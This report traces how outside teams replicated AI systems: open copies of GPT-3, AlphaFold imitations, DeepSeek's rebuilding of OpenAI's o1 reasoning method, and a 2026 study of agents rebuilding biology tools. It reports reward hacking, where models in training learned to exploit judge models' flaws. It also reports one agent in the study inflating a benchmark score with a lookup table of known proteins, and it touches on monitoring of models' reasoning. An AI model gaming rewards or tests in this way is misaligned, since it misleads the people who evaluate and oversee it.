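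The first open imitations came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. It produced GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021, according to its retrospective, *EleutherAI* (2022). GPT-NeoX-20B followed, with 20 billion. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe training it on 96 Nvidia A100 chips provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. Searching for good settings at that scale was impractical, so they took them from OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had not trained a 20-billion-parameter model, so they chose a learning rate between those it had used for its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. They also found a mistake in their code too late to restart the run, though small-scale experiments suggested that it did no harm.

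OpenAI had said only that GPT-3 learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia, and Black and colleagues called its training data almost certainly the biggest unknown in any comparison. EleutherAI had built its own collection, the Pile, from 22 sources including scientific papers, court opinions and computer code. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX consistently beat GPT-3 models at arithmetic, probably because the Pile contains many equations. GPT-NeoX also scored higher than an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 22 of 32 tests, tied on six and scored lower on four. The team called one of those four losses, a heavy one, "largely inexplicable".

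Meta built the first openly documented full-size copy of GPT-3. It aimed to match GPT-3's size and performance, and largely followed OpenAI's published settings (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). The model, OPT-175B, has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-3. Meta used 992 A100 chips, ten times as many as EleutherAI.

The run was difficult even though the team had the recipe. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times and to swap out more than 100 machines. Several times the model's errors suddenly began to climb, and the team went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate and continued. Meta published the logbook along with the code because research papers usually leave such details out. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights of the full model,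 and anyone could download the smaller ones.

Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and fell short on three. On the remaining tasks, either both models gave erratic results or Zhang and colleagues thought GPT-3's score was questionable. They left two tasks out of their averages because each seemed to favour one model. When the prompt included a few examples, OPT did somewhat worse. The paper's text describes the two models as similar on average, but the chart caption describes OPT as lagging behind.

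Some of the shortfall may be an artefact of how the models were tested. On one reading-comprehension test, Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's own model through OpenAI's paid service and couldn't obtain the score OpenAI had published. A copy's failure to match the published score on that test is therefore weak evidence that the copy is worse.

BLOOM followed in July 2022, with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an international collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face, trained it on a French public supercomputer. BigScience wanted a multilingual model and followed GPT-3 less closely than Meta had. For a given size, BLOOM has fewer layers than GPT-3, each with more attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a survey, reports that BLOOM's developers found it better than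 OPT across a range of tasks at every size. Since OPT roughly matched GPT-3, BLOOM plausibly did too, but this comparison is indirect.

Two years is a long time to replicate a model from a published method, and companies that didn't share their weights were faster. Zhang and colleagues list models of more than 100 billion parameters from AI21 Labs and DeepMind in 2021, and Black and colleagues counted nearly a dozen models in that class by April 2022. The two-year lag therefore measures how long it took for someone with a thousand chips to decide to release the weights.

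### AlphaFold 2: working from a talk

AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind showed it in November 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and won by a wide margin. DeepMind explained the method in a talk and a short abstract, but didn't publish the full paper and the code until July 2021.

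Meanwhile, researchers in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington tried to get results similar to AlphaFold 2's from what DeepMind had disclosed. They released their program, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021. Epoch AI describes them as a small team of academics who got "pretty close" within seven months using limited public information. The team said that RoseTTAFold's accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's but did not equal it.

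RoseTTAFold is the best of the four cases for judging whether outsiders can rebuild a secret method, because the method was mostly secret at the time. It is also one of the few in which the original method was later published. DeepMind's paper appeared on the same day as the journal version of Baker's, and comparing the two shows that Baker's team had reconstructed part of the method and invented the rest. The programs shared several central ideas but arranged them differently. RoseTTAFold works on the sequence, the distances between its parts and the three-dimensional shape all at once, while AlphaFold 2 does most of its work on the first two before it builds the shape.

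Baker's laboratory was better prepared than most outsiders, having worked on protein structure for decades and finished second in the same contest. Both its program and DeepMind's learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures, whereas nobody copying GPT-3 had the same data as its developer.

### AlphaFold 3: a paper without the code

AlphaFold 3 extends AlphaFold's structure predictions to proteins bound to other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code and weights, instead offering a website where researchers could run a limited number of predictions a day. Many scientists protested. The paper's long supplement, however, set out the algorithms step by step.

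For a skilled team, this was nearly as good as the code. Four months later, in September 2024, the San Francisco start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. The company reported a success rate of 77 per cent on PoseBusters, a test of how accurately a program places small molecules on proteins, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. The test has 428 structures, so the difference is about four structures and the two programs are effectively level. Baidu and ByteDance also built their own versions. In November, a group at MIT released Boltz-1 with its training code and reported accuracy on a par with AlphaFold 3. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's code a few days earlier, too late to have helped the group much.

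### What the outsiders had to work with

| Original, first shown | Outside system | Lag | Information available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Leahy's copy, June 2019 (not released) | No match | Paper with gaps | Perplexity 2.3 to 12.7 times GPT-2's |
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Paper with gaps, and Grover's code | Similar perplexity on most datasets |
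| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-NeoX-20B, April 2022 | No match at full size | Detailed paper | About a ninth of GPT-3's size; better at arithmetic than GPT-3 models of similar size |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 months | Detailed paper | Level on 10 tasks, behind on 3 |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 26 months | Detailed paper | Better than OPT on a range of tasks, by its developers' account |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | Under 7 months | Talk and abstract | Close, but less accurate |
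| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | Detailed paper | 77 per cent against 76 on PoseBusters |
| AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 months | Detailed paper | On a par, by its developers' account |

The lag before replication does not shrink as the developer publishes more. The copies of GPT-3 took the longest, even though they had one of the best descriptions to work from. RoseTTAFold took under seven months with the worst description. The price of the final training run explains the order of the lags much better. GPT-3's imitators mostly needed money, so the lag depended on when someone with enough chips took an interest.

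Replications seem to have come closer to the original when more detail was published. Teams with a full description matched the original, or nearly did. The Washington team, working from a talk, fell somewhat short, and Leahy, working from a paper with gaps, fell far short. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are so few cases and the teams differed enormously in skill. But if the pattern holds, withholding details lowers the quality of a competitor's version at first, without stopping the competitor from building something useful.

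None of these copies depended on distillation, so they avoid one problem that affects DeepSeek's R1. EleutherAI and Meta documented their data and published their code, and the protein programs learned mainly from public structures. But only AlphaFold 2 comes close to the situation a classification rule would create. In the other three cases, OpenAI and DeepMind published their main ideas but held back files. OPT is therefore good evidence that withholding weights doesn't stop a rich competitor, but almost no evidence about a method its developer never describes.

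### Attempts that nobody counts

A list of famous replications leaves out the people who tried and failed. Leahy's failure is on record only because he announced a success and then corrected it. If he had measured his model properly first, he might never have mentioned it. Solaiman and colleagues later still wrote that students in Munich and at Brown had "replicated GPT-2", which counts Leahy's model as a replication even though its perplexity was up to 12.7 times the original's.

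Other researchers may not be able to run a model even after it is released. Black and colleagues wanted to compare their model with Megatron-11B, an earlier model with public weights, but the code that came with it didn't work and they never got it to run. A count of open models based on announcements would have included Megatron-11B.

Successful replications can also go unpublished. In August 2019 OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized model. It said these conversations were difficult because they concerned proprietary systems. In November, Solaiman and colleagues reported that they had been largely unable to learn how far other replication efforts had progressed. Before the announcement, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would build something similar.

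Because the table leaves out failed replications, it makes replication look more reliable than it is and can't be used to calculate a success rate. It also leaves out some successes, which makes replication look slower. Some of OpenAI's five groups may well have matched GPT-2 before the Brown students did, in which case the true lag was under six months.

The second omission matters more for secrecy, because a secret is lost once one capable competitor works it out, however many others fail. But the choice of cases is also biased. People remember GPT-2 and AlphaFold as replication stories because somebody replicated them. A method that outsiders tried for years to rebuild without success would not have become a well-known case, and might not be known outside the company at all.

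### How far open models trail in 2026

More recently, on 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 as a model with open weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. In Moonshot's own tests, it outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, which led to claims that Chinese developers had caught up.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's essay from that month, disagreed. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no serious mathematics and nothing on computer security or biology. The essay relies instead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and takes account of how hard each of them is. On a preliminary estimate, Kimi-K3 fell between two American models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4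 to 5.3 months behind. Lines fitted to the two countries' best models gave about six months.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of index. On another popular index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi-K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. scaling01 trusts that index less as a measure of general ability because agent tasks and short programming problems make up more than half of its weight.

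These figures give the time since American companies had a model as good as Kimi-K3. Forecasts instead estimate how long open or Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scaling01 projected 8.6 to 8.8 months based on the record of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, and 11 months based on the national trend. In April, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by a roughly constant lag.

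GPT-3's recipe was public from the first day, but openly available models still took two years to match it. A five-month gap therefore doesn't show that a secret lasted five months.

The gap can also understate how long a method stays secret. scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for some of the Chinese companies' progress, though nobody knows how much. To that extent, the method is still secret after the gap closes. The same is true when a competitor reaches the same score by a different method, as BLOOM's developers may have done.

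Release dates also distort the comparison, because the gap between published models can shrink simply because the leader has stopped publishing. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In July, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back stronger models, and that Kimi-K3 would have looked much less impressive beside GPT-6 or Fable 5.1.

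Outsiders guessed publicly at closed models' designs in 2026, mostly at their size. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, as well as estimates of around 3 trillion for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Michael Truell, who runs the programming-tool company Cursor, said that Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models were similar in size to Cursor's 1.5-trillion-parameter model. scaling01 cites no confirmation from Anthropic or OpenAI for any of these figures, and says that most such numbers are not public. Even a correct figure would give a competitor much less than GPT-3's imitators got from OpenAI's paper, which also listed the number of layers, learning rates and batch sizes.

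## How outsiders rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, but kept secret how it had trained the model to reason at length before answering. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several benchmarks, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. GPT-3's imitators had OpenAI's published method and mostly needed money, but with o1, as with AlphaFold 2, outsiders had to work out much of the method themselves. The case therefore comes close to the situation a classification rule would create.

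### Before the release

OpenAI had been working on reasoning for about three years. Giambattista Parascandolo, one of o1's developers, joined in 2021 to work on it, and he described his early experiments in OpenAI's October 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. He had given GPT-3 a problem about a shop that sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos. The model gave the total weight as 46 kilos, which is the number of bags. When he told it to think first, it worked through the steps and reached the right answer, 322. But this was unreliable, and the model couldn't sustain it for long. Training examples were also scarce, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. OpenAI eventually used reinforcement learning to have the model develop its own way of reasoning.

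In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, it reported on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, which a Reuters source compared to STaR, a method Stanford researchers had published in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Willison (2024) identified the o1 models as the ones rumoured under the name Strawberry in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the day o1 was released.

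None of OpenAI's competitors released a comparable model in the almost ten months between the first report and o1. By that measure, OpenAI kept its method secret successfully, even though the project's name and purpose were public and a similar method had been published. According to an unconfirmed, second-hand account, OpenAI's staff thought other companies had already worked out something similar, but those companies were well behind. If so, OpenAI revealed more by releasing o1 than it expected to.

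But competitors could have been training reasoning models privately, as OpenAI was, so the lack of releases is weak evidence that they didn't know how. Others may never have tried, because a rumour that someone's model could do school mathematics was a poor reason to spend a large computing budget. The ten months may reflect competitors' doubts about the idea more than OpenAI's security.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

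OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave outsiders test scores, a short description of the training and samples of the model's reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. The released o1-preview solved 44.6 per cent, and the full o1, which customers could not yet use, solved 74.4 per cent.

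OpenAI credited the improvement to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught the model to reason productively. One chart showed o1's AIME score rising smoothly as OpenAI used more computation for this training. Another showed the score rising as the model used more computation on each answer. The company also published o1-preview's full reasoning on several problems, including a cipher whose decoded message was that there are three Rs in "strawberry".

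The announcement did not name the base model, describe the training problems or explain how OpenAI scored the answers. Users saw only a model-generated summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it had to leave the raw text unedited to monitor it for signs of problems such as manipulation, and it did not want to show users unedited text. It also cited "competitive advantage".

In the recorded talk, three weeks after the release, Ahmed El-Kishky, another of o1's developers, said that o1's ability to notice its mistakes, switch strategies and break problems into parts had emerged during reinforcement learning. This disclosure was more useful, because an imitator could infer from it that nobody needed to program these habits or write examples of them.

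### Search trees and step-by-step marking

Many outsiders expected o1 to be more complicated than this. One popular guess was that it used a search tree to explore many possible lines of reasoning and abandon the unpromising ones, as chess and Go programs do with sequences of moves. It would then need a way to evaluate them, and the obvious candidate was a process reward model, a second model trained to mark each step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

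On the day OpenAI released o1, a user on a forum for the proof-checking language Lean (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2024) outlined one version of the idea, which was to train a model to verify solutions, search for one that passes, and backtrack when an attempt fails. Three months later, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, still treated search as a main component.

These guesses were reasonable. Hunter Lightman, one of o1's developers, had led OpenAI's published research on step-by-step marking in 2023. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduced o1 as a combination of language models and the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which uses tree search. OpenAI's announcement also reported that o1 scored 93 per cent on AIME when it produced 1,000 answers to each problem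 and a "learned scoring function" ranked them. o1 scored 74 per cent without this addition, but a reader trying to work out OpenAI's method could easily have mistaken it for the main part.

DeepSeek tried both ideas and dropped them, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The company found it hard to define a single step of general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was correct. When another model judged the steps, the model in training learned to get high marks without reasoning well. Tree search was difficult because text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game. When DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

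The paper says that these failures do not prove the approaches unworkable. They show only that a developer could reach o1's scores without either approach, and OpenAI may still have used one of them. The day after R1's release, the researcher Nathan Lambert went further in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), writing that o1 had been an ordinary language model all along and that its new behaviors came from a lot of reinforcement learning.

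### The O1 Replication Journey

The best-documented early attempt to find the method came from a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which started the day OpenAI released o1. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers the group's first 26 days. The group wanted to work out how o1 reasoned and to publish its failed attempts along with the successful ones. It considered matching o1 extremely difficult with so little information, and did not try to.

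The team had eight samples of o1's reasoning from OpenAI's website. They counted tokens and lines and found that harder problems had longer texts. They also listed keywords, such as "wait" and "alternatively", that appeared where the model reconsidered. Two doctoral students in mathematics read o1's solutions and mapped how the arguments were structured. The team concluded that it needed training examples containing false starts and corrections, because ordinary worked solutions go directly to the answer.

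They tried four ways of producing such examples. In the first, a program built a tree of reasoning steps, used a process reward model to mark them, and joined correct and incorrect branches into one text. In the second, the model chose at each point whether to continue, reflect, go back or stop. In the third, one model solved the problem while another criticised it. In the fourth, people wrote down everything they thought while solving a problem, including their mistakes.

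With 327 training examples, models that learned from these longer texts scored about 8 percentage points higher on 500 MATH problems than the same models trained on direct solutions. Qin and colleagues called this training method "journey learning" and believed it was the most important part of o1's technology that they had decoded. They also admitted that they lacked the evidence to verify their explanation of why long reasoning works.

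The group had correctly inferred what o1's reasoning looked like, and imitating it helped. But they had not found the method OpenAI used to produce it. They were building the reasoning habits by hand, although El-Kishky had attributed those habits to reinforcement learning five days before their report's cut-off date.

In November the group took what it called a shortcut. *Scaling of Search and Learning* says the group prompted o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, to expand the summaries of its hidden reasoning into full workings, then trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the results. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reports that the Qwen model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 12 for o1-preview.

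A one-problem difference is too small to show that the copy was better than o1-preview, and the copy remained well behind o1-mini, the model it had learned from, which solved 21. More importantly, a largely academic group had copied a substantial part of the ability in less than three months while knowing little about how OpenAI had produced it. Hiding the raw reasoning had not prevented distillation. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* also warned that undisclosed distillation was widespread, which casts doubt on other claims from that autumn to have replicated o1.

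### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described two models. It built the first, R1-Zero, to test whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason. DeepSeek started from its base model V3 and skipped supervised fine-tuning. At each training step, the model received 32 problems and wrote 16 answers to each. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer only with the other answers to the same problem. It computes a number called the advantage:

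advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Ignoring the reward for format, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct answers and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so a problem is useful only if the base model can already solve it occasionally.

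Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. The Shanghai group had put the same signs of reconsidering into its examples by hand. R1-Zero may not have developed them from scratch, since V3's pretraining data, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges, contained a lot of mathematics and code, and with it many examples of reasoning that reinforcement learning could have amplified.

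R1-Zero was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the model for public use, in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples. It made these from R1-Zero's correct answers, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a more natural style.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This slightly lowered performance but made the text easier to follow.
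3. It had the resulting model solve many problems and kept the correct solutions. These supplied about 600,000 examples, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks before fine-tuning the base model again.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Other models judged these qualities, and DeepSeek used their scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the judges' flaws.

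The original paper left out the problems used for training, which Lambert called "absolutely crucial". A longer version later gave the number of problems of each type, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 from programming contests. It also estimated that the computing for R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, not counting the base model.

The longer version also reports that DeepSeek's early trials, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The method began to work only at 32 billion parameters and above. The Shanghai group's main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model. An outsider could have guessed the right method, tested it on a model of that size and wrongly concluded that it didn't work.

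### How close R1 came to o1

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the model with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. The last column gives reproduction fidelity.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 63.4 | 65.9 | 104% |
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 | 101% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7 | 71.5 | 94% |
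| Aider-Polyglot | Practical programming | 61.7 | 53.3 | 86% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 47.0 | 30.1 | 64% |

R1 did best on problems whose answers a program can check, the kind its main training rewarded. It did worst on factual recall, which probably depends more on the base model than on reasoning. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Small differences between the two models' scores may therefore reflect test conditions.

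R1's training data could also have included some of the test problems, despite DeepSeek's efforts to remove them. But R1 also came close to o1 on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after R1 was trained. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, and o1 solved 12.

The lag is shorter when measured against o1-preview, the model that people could use in September 2024. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview that November, and it scored 50 per cent on AIME in DeepSeek's comparison, while OpenAI had reported 44.6 per cent for o1-preview. On that one contest, outsiders caught up in about eleven weeks.

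Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. They released the weights of both models and samples of the data. According to the longer version of the paper, DeepSeek also gave the referees its data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The referees did not receive V3's pretraining text, where answers from OpenAI's models would be hardest to find. This helps explain why one referee still could not rule out distillation completely.

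### Why it took only 130 days

DeepSeek had much of what it needed before September 2024. It had published GRPO that February, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Sequoia Capital called combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Lambert considered R1's first two stages scaled-up versions of ideas researchers had been discussing extensively. His team at the Allen Institute for AI had trained a model, Tülu 3, with rewards for checkable answers, though usually for hundreds of steps, compared with thousands for R1-Zero.

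Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Like R1, it used neither tree search nor process reward models. Nobody outside DeepSeek had yet seen the R1 paper, so the two companies seem to have reached similar methods separately, as Joliot's and Fermi's groups did in 1939. However, both had been able to study o1 for four months, and without it they might not have got there at the same time.

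o1 showed that the investment would pay off. Almost ten months of rumours had produced no rival model, and then several appeared within about four months of the release. OpenAI's chart of scores rising with more training was especially valuable, because it gave competitors a reason to continue for thousands of steps when the first few hundred looked unimpressive. Interconnects draws a general lesson from R1: new technical recipes usually don't protect a company for long, because either leaks or the motivation from seeing a proof of concept gets the knowledge out.

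The hints about the method probably mattered less than the ability to test guesses on large models. Everyone read the same announcement, and many readers still wrongly inferred that the method used a search tree. DeepSeek could test several of the guesses at that scale and discard the ones that failed, which the Shanghai group could not afford to do.

Staff who change employers could plausibly carry such a secret with them, but there is no public evidence that this explains R1, and nobody has publicly linked DeepSeek to a hire from OpenAI's reasoning team. That team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), and one of its members, Ashvin Nair, now leads model development at Cursor.

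In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish the evidence. American agencies and Anthropic made more detailed accusations in 2026. Distilling in secret would certainly have been tempting, because distillation worked better than reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's own tests. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 47 per cent on AIME when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, while a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs reached 72.6 per cent.

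DeepSeek denies that it deliberately put OpenAI's answers into V3's pretraining data. It also gives V3's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1's release. If that cutoff is accurate, the OpenAI answers that DeepSeek found among its web pages came from models earlier than o1. Those answers could have made V3 a better starting point, but could not have shown it how o1 reasoned.

To test the point, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The model then scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's fine-tuned version scored 7.9. A model that had never seen o1's outputs could therefore learn to reason better by this method. But its score was far below R1's 79.8, so the experiment cannot show that R1 didn't need o1's outputs. DeepSeek also doesn't explain why this model improved when its early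 trials with models of the same size had failed.

The paper does not say when DeepSeek did the training for this test. Its description could mean that the experiment took place before o1 came out, which would be strong evidence of independent discovery, but the stated purpose was to use a base model from before o1.

Existing groundwork and o1's demonstration together best explain how quickly outsiders rebuilt the method. Distillation may have raised R1's scores, though outsiders can't tell by how much. It is less likely to have supplied the method, because o1's answers and summaries did not reveal how OpenAI had rewarded the model during training.

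### What OpenAI has confirmed

In the same week as the distillation accusation, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X. He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. His confirmation is credible because he knew OpenAI's method and had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. It is also compatible with the accusation, since a company can discover a training method independently and still use a competitor's outputs as data.

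He did not say which ideas he meant. OpenAI has confirmed that it used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, but in its announcement and talk it did not disclose the reward, the training problems, or whether it used search or process reward models. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the outside analysts at SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. DeepSeek therefore reconstructed at least part of the method, but it has shown only replication for the rest.

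In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models it uses to score answers in reinforcement learning had accidentally had access to the reasoning of the models being trained. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes this mistake and adds that Anthropic had made a similar one with several Claude models. Both companies thus use reinforcement learning to train reasoning, as DeepSeek does, but DeepSeek deliberately avoided using models as judges when it trained R1-Zero. The disclosure concerned OpenAI's recent models and does not reveal how OpenAI scored o1's answers in 2024.

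Reasoning models released after DeepSeek's R1 are weak evidence of how long OpenAI's method could have stayed secret, because their developers could read DeepSeek's paper. Lambert predicted at once that people would build on its recipe. Kimi 1.5 and QwQ are better evidence because they came out before their developers could have used that recipe. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, and Lambert thought the company was probably still ahead technically. But DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

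## AI agents that rebuild tools and results from short descriptions

Rebuilding o1's method took DeepSeek four months, a large computing budget and experienced staff. By 2026, AI agents (language models that write and run code and carry out long tasks on their own) could do some kinds of rebuilding in hours. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published the closest AI counterpart to the Nth Country Experiment. They gave agents a written description of a tool, withheld the original and measured what the agents built.

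### How ReproBAIT worked

Developers of biological AI tools sometimes publish a paper but withhold the code, either to sell access or because someone could misuse the tool. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested how much protection this gives. They chose three tools and one measure for each:

- ProteinMPNN takes the backbone of a protein and proposes a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that shape. The measure is how often the proposal matches the natural protein, position by position. The released tool scores 50.9 per cent, and guessing would score about 5.
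- RFdiffusion3 generates new protein shapes. The measure is how many of 100 shapes pass a computer check that a real sequence could fold into them. The released tool scores 95 per cent.
- A closed-source tool, which the team does not name for commercial reasons, generates candidate drug molecules. The measure is how many of them are chemically valid. Its developers reported 97.5 per cent.

Anyone can download the code and weights of ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3. The third tool's developers described their method in a paper but released neither.

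The team tested Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T. It also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused, so the results may understate what the best agents could do. Each agent made three attempts at each tool from the paper's abstract and three from the full paper with its supplements, 72 in all. Each attempt could last up to 12 hours on one graphics chip. The agents could use the internet only to install standard software.

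The team gave agents the training data and a way to check their progress, but hid the test data. ReproBAIT measures replication by comparing only scores, so agents could use any design.

### What the agents built

The table gives average reproduction fidelity, with the original tool's score as 100 per cent.

| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract | ProteinMPNN, paper | Closed tool, abstract | Closed tool, paper | RFdiffusion3, abstract | RFdiffusion3, paper |
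|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 | 101.6 | 100.7 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 | 100.8 | 99.5 | 101.1 (lookup table) | 99.6 (lookup table) |
| Kimi-K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 100.7 | 99.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 | 76.7 | 100.5 | 99.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

All four agents matched the closed-source tool. But the original scored 97.5 per cent, so even a perfect score would be a fidelity of only 102.6. At least 96.9 per cent of the valid molecules in every attempt were distinct, so the agents had not cheated by repeating a few easy ones. A valid molecule need not be useful, however, and the test left out the parts of the tool that search for molecules with particular properties.

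On ProteinMPNN, the best attempt by Claude Opus 5 reached 112.5 per cent of the published performance, matching the natural protein at about 57 per cent of positions, compared with 51 per cent for the original. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't consider this a better tool, because the agent was trying to raise one number and the original developers had wider aims. Opus worked only from the abstract. When the researchers ran ProteinMPNN's own training code under the same limits, for 12 hours on the same chip, it reached only 89 per cent of the published performance, although nobody had adjusted that code for such a short run.

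No agent convincingly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores look perfect because it built a lookup table of known proteins and returned those. Between 86 and 98 per cent of its shapes were nearly identical to entries in the Protein Data Bank. Natural proteins can fold, so they passed the check.

Opus's two best attempts scored 57.9 and 60 per cent, but these scores are also doubtful. Almost none of the shapes they produced contained a beta sheet, one of the two main patterns in protein structure, while 98 of the released tool's 100 shapes did. Shapes without sheets may be easier to fold, which would inflate the score. Kimi-K3 scored zero six times.

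The original RFdiffusion3 code also scored zero after 12 hours on one chip, so the agents may have failed because the time was too short. Their failure is weak evidence that agents can't rebuild a complicated tool.

An attempt cost $12.73 on average for the closed tool, $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $31.24 for RFdiffusion3, counting the agent and the chip. All 72 attempts together cost about $1,500. For comparison, Muthupandiyan and colleagues mention OpenFold, an earlier project in which dozens of academics retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch.

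### What the agents may have remembered

ProteinMPNN dates from 2022, so the language models' pretraining data may include its paper and code. An agent that reproduces memorized code is not rebuilding the tool from a description, so the team looked for signs of memorization in two ways.

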